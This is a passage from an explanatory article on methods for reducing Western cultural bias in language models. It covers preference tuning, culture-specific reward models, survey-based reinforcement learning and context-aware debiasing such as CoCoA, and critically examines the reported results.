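| Espresso (rejected) | −40 | −42 | −2 |

Before training, the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the margin is 3 − (−2) = 5. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.474. The sikhye answer was about one-seventh as likely as the espresso answer before training and is now about twenty times as likely.

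With a larger β, training changes the model less. At a β of 0.5, the same margin gives a loss of only 0.079, so moving further from the reference model would lower the loss only a little. The loss depends only on the margin, so the trained copy could reach 0.474 by making the espresso answer much less likely without making the sikhye answer any more likely.

Several related methods change parts of this procedure. KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad, and SimPO doesn't use a reference model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler still, because it trains the model to imitate good answers and doesn't use rejected ones.

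### Judgments on Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested the argument for local judges most directly. Its dataset has 3,490 questions and 31,700 rated answers in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. The questions cover cultural entities such as dishes and places, opinions about them, social norms, everyday common sense, and language, including proverbs and slang.

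The team judged only 457 of the 14,210 Arabic examples in Aya, a large multilingual collection, to be culturally relevant. Examples about social norms and common sense were especially scarce, probably because people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. Native speakers who had studied abroad therefore searched social media for posts about culture shock and used them to write 646 new questions. One question in the dataset is whether a Chinese cinema ticket gives the start time of the film or of the trailers.

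The main raters were two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese. The Chinese and Arab raters were university students, and the Japanese raters were workers with degrees and experience abroad. For each question, they read answers from nine models, ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted native speakers' expectations. Nine other raters scored a sample of the same answers, and their agreement with the main raters was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement must have been easier because Guo and colleagues had left out divisive subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified.

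To build a training pair, the team took the highest-rated answer to a question as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. They kept 150 questions per culture for testing and trained four small open models on the rest. GPT-4o scored the test answers from 1 to 10 against a human-written reference, and its scores had a 0.93 correlation with those of native speakers. The table shows average scores before and after DPO.

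| Model | Arab culture | Chinese culture | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 → 5.85 | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.62 → 5.06 | 7.29 → 7.61 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 → 3.87 | 3.78 → 4.89 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 → 2.39 | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, by up to 29%, although Mistral barely improved on Chinese and Japanese culture, where its initial knowledge was limited. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen and Gemma models of several sizes on part of the Chinese data, and training on even a quarter of the pairs helped.

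Training on cultural judgments also worked better than training on generic ones. The team ran DPO on three general-purpose preference datasets: translated versions of OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, and the Chinese and Japanese judgments from HelpSteer3. Models trained on CARE scored higher in 26 of the 28 comparisons and slightly lower in the other two. Guo and colleagues stress that CARE used 3 to 17 times fewer examples, but that is true only in comparison with the Arabic datasets and the Japanese version of OpenOrca. The generic Chinese datasets were at most a third larger than CARE's, and the HelpSteer3 datasets were smaller.

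DPO beat SFT on CARE's own data for every model and culture, and SFT left seven of the twelve scores lower than before training. Qwen's score on Chinese culture, for example, fell from 7.29 to 5.40. Seeing a rejected answer next to a preferred one seems to teach these models something they don't learn from imitating preferred answers alone.

Prompting came closer to matching tuning. Guo and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the untuned models, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one giving the model a role to play. Tuning alone scored higher than each of them in nine of twelve cases. But Qwen's best score on Chinese culture, 7.94, came from a role-play prompt without tuning. For a culture that a model already represents well, a prompt may therefore work as well as tuning on several thousand human ratings. With the role-play prompt in place, tuning still raised nine of the twelve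 scores, so the two methods can also work together.

The team also tested the models on two other benchmarks in the local languages, to see whether they had learned more than how to answer CARE's style of question. Most tuned models improved on BLEnD, which asks short-answer questions about everyday life and covers Chinese and Arabic but not Japanese. They also improved on the Chinese and Japanese parts of Include, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge that draws partly on professional exams. Tuning did not help on the Arabic part of Include. This may be because Arabic had the fewest training questions (644, against 1,513 for Chinese), or because exam facts vary more than proverbs do between the 22 Arab countries, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

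CARE's questions are about particular cultures, so it shows only that tuning improves answers when the culture is already clear. It does not show what a tuned model suggests for dinner when nobody has mentioned a country, which is where the model's default matters most. Its preference pairs also mix local taste with general quality. GPT-4o's answers averaged over 8 on the test questions and Mistral-7B's under 4, so the preferred answer probably often came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. Some of the gain may come from learning to answer more like GPT-4o.

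Tuning lasts longer than a prompt in the sense that nobody has to repeat it. But scores taken straight after training cannot show whether the change would last through the developer's next round of general-purpose tuning.

### One Arab culture or twenty-two

In CARE, two students supplied most of the judgments for the whole Arab world. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the 22 Arab League countries separately. For example, its dataset, ArabPref, describes alcohol as strictly prohibited in Saudi Arabia and Libya, permitted in certain venues in Jordan, and subject to more liberal norms in Lebanon. The dataset has 31,060 training pairs in English and Arabic, covering about 200 aspects of life.

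Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turned travel blogs, embassy advice and a collection of online posts about culture into pairs of encouraged and discouraged behaviour. Forty native speakers, almost all living in the country they assessed, checked the test material and rejected about 15% of the candidate pairs. If the training pairs contain a similar share of errors, local people would dispute roughly one in seven of them.

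Liang and colleagues also trained models on CARE's Arabic pairs, which gives an independent check. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included the opposite behaviour and customs from other Arab countries, and had GPT-4o rate written answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. The results below are for Jais, an Arabic-centred model with 7 billion weights, tested in Arabic.

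| Training data (DPO) | Multiple choice, % correct | Written answers, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 3.40 |
| CARE | 45.6 | 3.36 |
| ArabPref | 40.2 | 4.24 |
| Both | 43.1 | 4.28 |

Tuning on CARE produced the largest gain in choosing the right custom but no gain in writing about it, while tuning on ArabPref produced almost the reverse pattern. A developer who ran only one of the tests would misjudge one of the datasets. The results also varied by model and language. CARE raised the multiple-choice score of Qwen 2.5 7B by about four points in English but not at all in Arabic. Liang and colleagues conclude that no training method helps every model and language.

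Larger models did better still without any of this tuning. GPT-5.4 answered 75.9% of the Arabic multiple-choice questions correctly and Qwen3.6-Plus 76.5%, compared with 58.7% for the best tuned small model. In CARE, GPT-4o also scored well above every tuned model. For someone choosing a model today, size matters more than tuning on local preferences. Whether the same tuning would improve the largest models is unknown, because neither team tuned a model with more than 14 billion weights.

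### Reward models for particular countries

Many developers still use a reward model because, once trained on human judgments, it can score any number of new answers. The model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It estimates the probability that a person prefers answer y₊ to y₋ as σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), and training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high when people did prefer y₊.

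Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *CRISP* that general-purpose reward models are poor judges of cultural behaviour. They had language models write 16 answers to each question about a delicate social situation, and had reward models choose the best. On a benchmark called CultureForest, answers chosen at random scored 56.9. Those chosen by seven general-purpose reward models, the largest with 70 billion weights, scored slightly worse, between 54.5 and 56.2. Answers chosen by a model with 4 billion weights that Yuan and colleagues had trained on cultural comparisons scored 60.2.

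Training a language model with a reward model magnifies the reward model's faults. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a general-purpose reward model, its CultureForest score fell from 56.2 to 24.0, while training with their own cultural reward model raised it to 57.6. These results are good evidence that training on generic judgments can move a model away from local norms, although the general-purpose reward model improved Qwen3-4B's scores on two other cultural tests. The results don't show that using local people's preferences would solve the problem, because an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the answers for the cultural reward model by comparing them with written norms.

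*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) keeps human judges but does not treat all their judgments equally. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people around the world rated models' answers in English conversations, often on controversial subjects. Most of a Chilean judge's preferences, such as preferring a clear answer to a muddled one, are ones anyone would share. The paper's method, SCPO, therefore compares each judgment with the score from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data.

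SCPO first discards pairs on which the global model already agrees with the local judge. It keeps a pair only if the global model's probability for the judge's choice is below a threshold, 0.5 in the basic version. It then gives each remaining pair a weight,

W = min(1, e^((r_global(x, y₊) − r_global(x, y₋))/T)),

where y₊ is the answer the local judge preferred, y₋ is the one they rejected, and T sets how sharply the weight falls. With T at 1, a pair on which the global model scores the judge's choice 0.5 points lower has a weight of 0.61. If the gap is 3 points, the weight is only 0.05. Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement is likely to be a real cultural difference, whereas an extreme one is more likely to be an error or an unrepresentative view.

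Reward models were trained for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, starting from two existing ones. The table shows how often, on average, the models picked the answer that a person from the relevant country had preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All local pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 62.9% |
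| Discarding only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Discarding and weighting (SCPO) | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| SCPO with adjusted settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

The headline gain of "up to 7 points" is for Mexico with the OpenAssistant model. The largest average gain in the table over ordinary training on all the local pairs is 1.3 points, and with the newer and larger Tülu 3 the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training. SCPO's clearer advantage is that it trains on fewer pairs, having discarded between half and two thirds of them. The choice of which pairs to discard also matters. In a separate comparison, the OpenAssistant average was 60.3% when the team discarded pairs at random and 63.7% when they discarded the same number by their own rule. The latter is 1.6 points above ordinary training.

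A second test compared the reward scores with survey answers. The average match with national opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, but it covers only four countries, which Oh and colleagues chose because SCPO had done best there in the PRISM test. In one of the four, Australia, the match fell slightly.

SCPO's weighting is at odds with the reason for hiring local judges. The further a Mexican judge's preference departs from the global model's, the less it counts, so local judgments have the least influence where the global model may be most wrong. The weighting may also filter out hostile or careless ratings. The size of a disagreement doesn't show whether it reflects a real local preference or a bad rating, and Oh and colleagues say that only ethnographic work could establish which preferences are authentic. All of these results concern how well the reward models judge answers; the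 experiments did not use those models to train a chat model.

### Consensus between languages

Human judgments are expensive, and Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) do not use them in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. They address the way a model instructed that its user is British can still name Shakespeare when the user asks in English about literature and Cervantes when the user asks in Spanish.

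C-3PO asks a model the same multiple-choice question in eight languages, with references to particular countries removed. The option the model chooses in the most languages becomes the preferred answer, provided the model chose it in at least two and there is no tie. Where the model chose a different option, that option becomes the rejected answer for that language. For the other languages, the rejected answer is a random alternative. C-3PO then uses DPO to train the model on all eight versions of the question together.

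Resck and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Unusable answers count as disagreements. The table also shows how often answers matched the nationality in the prompt and the accuracy on BLEnD questions about the eight countries in the training data.

| Model | Agreement between languages | Match with stated nationality | BLEnD accuracy |
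|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.31 → 0.41 | 42.4% → 43.2% | 62.7% → 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 → 0.48 | 49.9% → 43.1% | 69.8% → 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.58 → 0.66 | 58.4% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 71.1% |

Stating a nationality in the prompt, without any training, raised agreement by much less, to averages of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62. Training mainly harmed Llama, which became worse both at following the stated nationality and at answering cultural questions. A version with a looser consensus rule recovered most of that loss.

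Consistency is a different aim from reducing a preference for dominant cultures, since a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages is consistent. The consensus answers leaned further towards the United States than the models' original answers, by up to 4.1 percentage points. But after training, no country's share of a model's answers had moved by more than 1.2 points, so C-3PO left the preference for some countries roughly as it was. The training questions stated no nationality, so language was the only cultural cue, and C-3PO taught the models to give it less weight. Someone who asks in Persian and says nothing else about themselves may be worse off as a result. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the language is often right in that situation, and recommend consistency training only where the user's culture is explicit.

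### Rewards based on national surveys

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took the judgments from the World Values Survey. They selected 62 questions on which the most common answer differs between countries, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement. For Turkey, one statement is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. They then sorted the questions into eight groups by subject, such as religion, gender roles and work.

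Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and receives a reward for each. For every training question, a program finds the closest group of statements for the target country, and GPT-4o-mini compares the model's answers with those statements. An answer earns +1 if it supports at least one, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated.

The program scores each answer relative to the others the model wrote to the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four answers earn +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so their relative scores are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the top answer more likely and the bottom one less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

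Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with 500 questions for each of nine countries: Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States. The table shows averages across the nine countries. The survey score measures how closely the model's answers match the country's distribution of answers, with 100 as a perfect match. The Hofstede score is the model's distance from the country on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, so lower is better. The last column shows the model's accuracy at spotting offensive or hateful text in the local language.

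| Method | Survey match | Hofstede distance | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Survey statements in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| SFT, all nine countries | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, all nine countries | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

Reinforcement learning beat both imitation and prompting on all three tests. The survey match is the least impressive result, because the rewards came from the same survey. CultureRL also outperformed the untuned model on the Hofstede questionnaire and the moderation task, which are further from the training material.

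These gains depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments, which agreed with human labels in 81% of 101 Chinese examples. They also depend on treating the most common survey answer as the correct one. In one example, a user asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The response from the SFT model for Iraq discusses the conflict the person might feel. The CultureRL model's response is yes, with the importance of family in Iraqi culture as the reason. That reflects what most Iraqis said in the survey, but someone who asks this has probably already departed from the majority view.

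### Reducing offence is a different goal

Preference tuning can also make a model less likely to insult a culture. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this in *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*. Its test questions cover eleven cultures, which the team identified by language. Many questions contain a hostile premise, such as the idea that Bengalis exploit the poor, and a good answer rejects it. The score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 and a safety classifier label harmful, with human experts settling disagreements.

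A model could score perfectly by refusing every question and still recommend espresso to everyone who wanted a Korean drink. The reverse is also possible, as in the stories about poor Arab characters that Naous and colleagues collected.

In the training pairs for most of the harmful questions, the preferred answer was a safe one from a Llama model and the rejected answer was a harmful one that the team had asked Mistral to write. In other pairs both answers were safe, and GPT-4 chose between them. Students from each culture had checked the test questions, but models supplied and ranked the answers, so a model trained on these pairs learns a general idea of safety more than any local view of what is offensive.

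The team compared DPO with ORPO, a related method that adds a penalty on the odds of the rejected answer. The table shows the percentage of answers to single questions that were harmful. The "global" questions apply the same accusations to every culture, and the "local" ones cover sensitive points in a particular culture.

| Model | Questions | Untuned | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Global | 17.7 | 14.7 | 3.1 |
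| Mistral 7B | Local | 72.0 | 38.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Global | 36.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | Local | 35.0 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| Phi 4B | Global | 9.3 | 32.6 | 3.1 |
| Phi 4B | Local | 35.6 | 56.4 | 2.4 |

Banerjee and colleagues report that harmful output from Mistral fell from 71.96% to 3.07%, but the first figure is for local questions and the second for global ones. On the local questions alone, ORPO's improvement was slightly larger than those figures suggest. DPO helped far less, and it made Phi markedly worse on both sets. They suggest that DPO lacks a mechanism for directly making unsafe answers unlikely. That fits DPO's formula, which rewards a wider gap between two answers even if the harmful one remains fairly probable. It does not explain why Phi's harmful answers became more common than before.

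## The case for preferences that depend on context

Tuning on local judgments shifts what a model favours, but how far it should favour a culture depends on the question. A model that recommends sikhye, a Korean rice drink, to everyone has replaced one bias with another. Researchers disagree about what debiasing should aim for. One aim is neutrality, where the model is equally likely to favour items from different cultures in every context. Another is context-dependence, where the model favours Korean drinks when the question is about Korea and has no systematic preference when nothing in the question points to a culture.

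### Equal treatment as the goal

The goal of neutrality comes from research on gender, racial and religious stereotypes. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". By its definition, an unbiased model assigns this sentence the same probability with "soft" in the blank as with "determined". The StereoSet benchmark measures bias with a stereotype score, which is the percentage of such pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, and the target is 50%.

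BiasEdit trains small auxiliary networks to calculate changes to a few of the model's weights. Its training loss is

loss = D(P_s, P_a) + D(P_a, P_s) + λ · D(P_m before, P_m after)

P_s, P_a and P_m are the model's probabilities for the stereotyped version of a sentence, the opposite version and a meaningless one ("Girls tend to be more fish than boys"). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Reducing the loss brings the probabilities of the stereotyped and opposite versions closer together, while the term weighted by λ preserves the model's general language ability.

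On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the stereotype score fell from 72 to 49 for gender, from 65 to 54 for race and from 61 to 51 for religion. The protection was incomplete, because the model ranked meaningful words above meaningless ones 10 to 13 percentage points less often.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar goal, that a neutral word should be equally probable in two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Its method, BiasUnlearn, makes stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely. If the score for one type of bias drops below 50, the program swaps the two sets of sentences so that training doesn't create the reverse stereotype. The same Llama model's overall score fell from 67.7 to 51.7, with almost no loss of general language ability.

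Both methods work well for stereotypes. But if a developer applied the same goal to drinks, the model would have to give sikhye the same probability in a sentence about Italy as in one about Korea. Lee and colleagues object that uniform neutrality removes correct associations along with wrong ones, an effect they call cultural homogenisation.

### When equal treatment is a mistake

Fairness researchers have raised a similar objection. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) describe Google's Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

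Their own benchmark has eight sets of questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 call for treating them alike. One question asks whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume contest, or whether both should feel equally free to wear one. The benchmark has two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

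contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

A is the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups. B and C count its wrong answers to questions where it should distinguish between them, but picks the wrong group or treats both alike. D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when it should treat them alike. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness, and one that always distinguishes between them loses points on contextual awareness.

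GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B were almost perfect on older fairness tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. Prompts that told models to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so neither kind of blanket instruction helps a model recognise when differences matter.

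### How CoCoA trains for both contexts

CoCoA, which Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, includes context in its training. Each example combines a local item and a Western one with two sentences. For sikhye and espresso, the grounded sentence might be "A representative Korean dessert drink ___" and the neutral one "Alone at home, drinking ___". Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

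1. The program scores both items in both sentences, with the same correction for word frequency as in the corrected CBS. The score is s(e|c) = ℓ(e|c) − α · ℓ₀(e), where ℓ(e|c) is the log-probability of item e in context c and ℓ₀(e) is the original model's log-probability for it without context. The correction is full in grounded contexts (α = 1) but only partial in neutral ones (α = 0.3), where a full correction would leave little difference to train on.
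2. For each sentence, it subtracts the Western item's score from the local item's to get the gap, Δ(c).
3. It computes three losses from the gaps and adjusts the adapter to reduce their weighted sum.

The grounded loss rewards a higher score for the local item in the grounded context, c_g:

L_g = −log σ(Δ(c_g)/τ)

This has the same form as the DPO loss, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The neutral loss penalises any gap in the neutral context, c_n, whichever item is ahead:

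L_n = (Δ(c_n)/κ)²

The drift penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original gap in that context, Δ₀(c_n):

L_d = ((Δ(c_n) − Δ₀(c_n))/λ)²

Here κ and λ are scaling constants, both set to 10. By default, the grounded loss and the drift penalty each have a weight of 1, and the neutral loss has a weight of 2.

Suppose, for illustration, that sikhye scores 2 in the Korean sentence and espresso scores 3. The gap (sikhye's score minus espresso's) is −1, and the grounded loss is 1.31. If training widens the gap to +6, the loss falls to about 0.002. Making espresso less likely everywhere would also lower this loss, but it would create a gap in the neutral sentence, which the other two losses penalise. Because both sentences use the same two drinks, the model can keep all three losses low only by responding to the context.

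The neutral loss and the drift penalty pull towards different values, zero and the original gap. Lee and colleagues show that their weighted sum is smallest at Δ = ρΔ₀, where

ρ = (w_d/λ²) / (w_n/κ² + w_d/λ²)

and w_n and w_d are the two weights. With the default settings ρ is one third, so if espresso was originally 3 points ahead in the neutral sentence, these two losses favour a lead of 1 point. The method therefore aims to shrink the model's existing preference in neutral contexts rather than remove it.

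CoCoA also has a step for resolving conflicts between the grounded and neutral goals. When the two would move the adapter's weights in opposing directions, the step removes part of the conflicting movement and protects whichever goal is further from its target. The gains did not depend mainly on this step. Llama 3.1 8B's average CBS was 15.2 in grounded contexts and 50.3 in neutral ones with the step, and 15.3 and 49.9 when a plain sum replaced it.

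### Results and ablations

Lee and colleagues tested CoCoA on CAMeL and Camellia, in ten languages, with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The average CBS in grounded contexts fell from 43 to 24. It fell for all four models, most for Mistral (46.6 to 20.6) and least for Gemma (47.4 to 35.5), but the gains varied widely between languages. The neutral score was 50.2, close to the target of 50. None of the test items or sentences had appeared in training, so the gains did not come simply from memorising which items belong to which culture.

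The team also adapted BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn by replacing the stereotypes with pairs of local and Western items. The table compares the three methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Korean, grounded | Korean, neutral | Ten languages, grounded | Ten languages, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 49.4 | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| BiasUnlearn | 47.0 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 47.2 |
| BiasEdit | 20.8 | 21.8 | 36.9 | 36.7 |
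| CoCoA | 3.6 | 51.3 | 15.2 | 50.3 |

In Korean, BiasEdit more than halved the Western preference in grounded contexts, but it made the model favour Korean items almost as strongly in neutral ones. CoCoA reduced the grounded score much further and left the neutral score close to 50.

Lee and colleagues' method of measuring neutral scores may exaggerate BiasEdit's failure. BiasEdit tries to equalise ordinary probabilities, but this test uses the corrected CBS. Since espresso is a more common word than sikhye, a model that gave both drinks the same probability would count as preferring sikhye. The comparison is also uneven because the two older methods trained only on neutral sentences, while CoCoA trained on both neutral and grounded ones.

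The Korean scores also illustrate homogenisation poorly. The untreated model barely distinguished between the two contexts, so it had little correct association to lose. The Vietnamese scores are a better example, because BiasEdit raised the untreated model's low grounded score from 12.8 to 32.4.

Removing parts of CoCoA provides stronger evidence because the method and data source stay the same. These results are averages over the ten languages for Llama 3.1 8B.

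| Version | Grounded CBS | Neutral CBS |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| CoCoA with default weights | 15.1 | 53.3 |
| Without the grounded loss | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Without the neutral loss | 13.4 | 37.0 |
| Without the drift penalty | 15.2 | 58.8 |

Without the grounded loss, CoCoA trained only for balance and left the model worse at responding to a cue than before training. Without the neutral loss, the preference for local items extended to sentences that gave no reason for it. These results support training on both contexts, although the second effect was moderate, with a neutral score only about 6 points below the untreated model's.

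CoCoA achieved most of its improvement by making Western items less likely. In grounded contexts, the average log-probability of a Western item fell by 6.87, while that of a local item rose by only 0.21. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the model is learning that espresso is a poor answer when someone asks for a Korean drink, not that Koreans always drink sikhye. The adapter had almost no effect on the stereotypes that BiasEdit targets, with the StereoSet stereotype score going from 66.4 to 66.2. Accuracy on five general tests fell by less than 0.4 points.

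In neutral contexts, however, Western items gained more than local ones (1.26 against 0.38 on average), because the untreated model had leaned slightly towards local items on the corrected measure. A corrected score of 50 also doesn't mean that the model would suggest Korean and Western drinks equally often. CoCoA makes a model respond to cues, so it does little for someone who gives no cue and receives a list of Western dishes.

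Prompting did not produce the same effect. Lee and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that they were a person from the relevant culture, and a second version of the prompt also told them to think about how that culture differs from Western ones. The grounded scores stayed within a point of the untreated models' scores, and the neutral scores moved slightly further from 50. Llama had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain its result, but Qwen had been.

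### When less bias means less common sense

Instructions to avoid bias can also remove cultural knowledge unrelated to Western items. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Japanese with SOBACO, a benchmark that pairs questions about stereotypes with questions about everyday cultural knowledge.

In one pair, Sato and Suzuki went to the same high school, and the question is which has the higher status. The stereotype version adds that Sato's education ended there while Suzuki graduated from a prestigious university, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the cultural version, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters the meeting room, so the answer is Sato. The team wrote 66 such pairs and varied the names, wording and order of the options to produce 5,976 questions of each type.

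They tested ten models, including Llama 3.1, the Japanese Swallow models and GPT-4o mini, with four prompts intended to reduce bias. The most effective prompts had the model either identify the stereotyped option before answering or answer a second time without stereotypes. These prompts also reduced cultural accuracy the most. In the worst case, a model lost 75% of its original accuracy on the cultural questions. Across all models and prompts, the correlation between the change in bias and the change in cultural accuracy was 0.61, so larger reductions in bias tended to come with larger losses of accuracy. The correlation between the change in bias and the change in accuracy on a general common-sense test was only 0.03.

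Fine-tuning had a similar drawback. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Swallow model on bias questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion, none of which are SOBACO categories. The model became less biased, but also less accurate on the Japanese cultural questions.

The models lost accuracy mainly because they answered "unknown" more often. That answer is always correct in the stereotype version but correct for only about 2% of the cultural questions, so a model that always gave it would appear perfectly unbiased and seem to know almost nothing about Japanese culture. The general test had no "unknown" option, which probably explains part of the contrast between the two correlations. SOBACO therefore shows that these remedies make models answer "unknown" more often without making them better at recognising when that answer is correct, but it does not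 show that they erase cultural knowledge.

Models may handle relevant differences between groups better if they first decide whether a case calls for equal or different treatment, and then answer accordingly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise these differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. They tested the two-step method on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, using four question sets from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, one of them on cultural appropriation. The method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But that score doesn't penalise models for seeing differences where none matter, and supplying the correct first decision did not always improve the final answer.

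### The reply for neutrality

CoCoA treats a cultural cue as either present or absent, and native speakers labelled the sentences in advance. Cues in ordinary conversations are less clear. Someone might write in English, mention a French shop and ask what to cook, without saying where they live or which cuisine they want. A defender of neutrality can argue that a model should not guess.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested how models handle such hints. They wrote 4,992 conversations for ten countries. Some gave no clue to the user's country, some stated it outright ("I am from France"), and others hinted at it, for example by mentioning a purchase from the French retailer Fnac or giving a phone number in the French format. Most of the conversations ended with a question about a measurement in a picture, such as the temperature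 on a thermometer. A French user should get the answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit.

The best models from four families, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, could identify the user's country about 80% of the time from one hint and almost always from two. They were much slower to use the right units, but the larger models almost closed this gap when prompted to work out the user's background before answering. Preferences can therefore depend on implicit cues in principle, although a method that recognises only explicit cues will miss them.

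However, Miao and colleagues chose units because they are an easy case. A country's units are standard, and a wrong guess does little harm. Shopping at Fnac is much weaker evidence of what someone eats or believes, and they may have moved to France last month. Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to more than one culture.

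Names are especially unreliable cues. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) points out that Jean is a woman's name in English but a man's in French, and that Sameer suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. In one of its examples, the text only hinted at a person's group, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the stereotyped answer even though the context supported a different one. However, in *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), replacing a stated nationality with a typical name reduced stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them.

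Benchmarks that penalise excessive neutrality can come close to rewarding stereotypes. Satyadev, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Equal Isn't Fair*, asked models whether French or Albanian society is more comfortable expressing emotions and enjoying life's pleasures. They counted "They do not differ much" as a mistake because France and Albania score very differently on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. A difference between national averages may justify saying that the two societies differ, but not assuming that a particular Albanian user is reserved. The mistake was also rare in large models. Qwen3-235B called the two countries in a pair equal in only 0.1% of its answers, compared with 14% for Llama 3.2 1B.

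People also disagree about whether language systems should adapt their responses. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) changed names, roles, locations, dialect and style in the text they gave to systems, and examined how people thought the systems should respond. People who wanted the response to adapt cited social norms and cultural differences, while those who wanted it to stay the same worried about false assumptions, or thought adaptation was unnecessary or too difficult for a machine to do well.

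These objections apply mainly to guesses about the user. A model can answer a request for a Korean drink without guessing anything about the person asking, so the case for context-dependence still holds where the cue is explicit. Where the cue is weak, a model can offer several answers instead of choosing one culture or giving a bland response. Wang and colleagues point to a precedent in machine translation. The Turkish "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor".

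## Is local knowledge present but unused, or missing from the training data?

When a model gives a Kenyan user an American answer, it may never have learned the Kenyan one, or it may have learned it and not used it. Prompts, preference tuning and activation steering can only draw out knowledge the model already has. For example, preference tuning can teach a model when to recommend sikhye, a Korean drink, only if the model has already learned what sikhye is. If the knowledge is missing, the model needs new training text or retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt.

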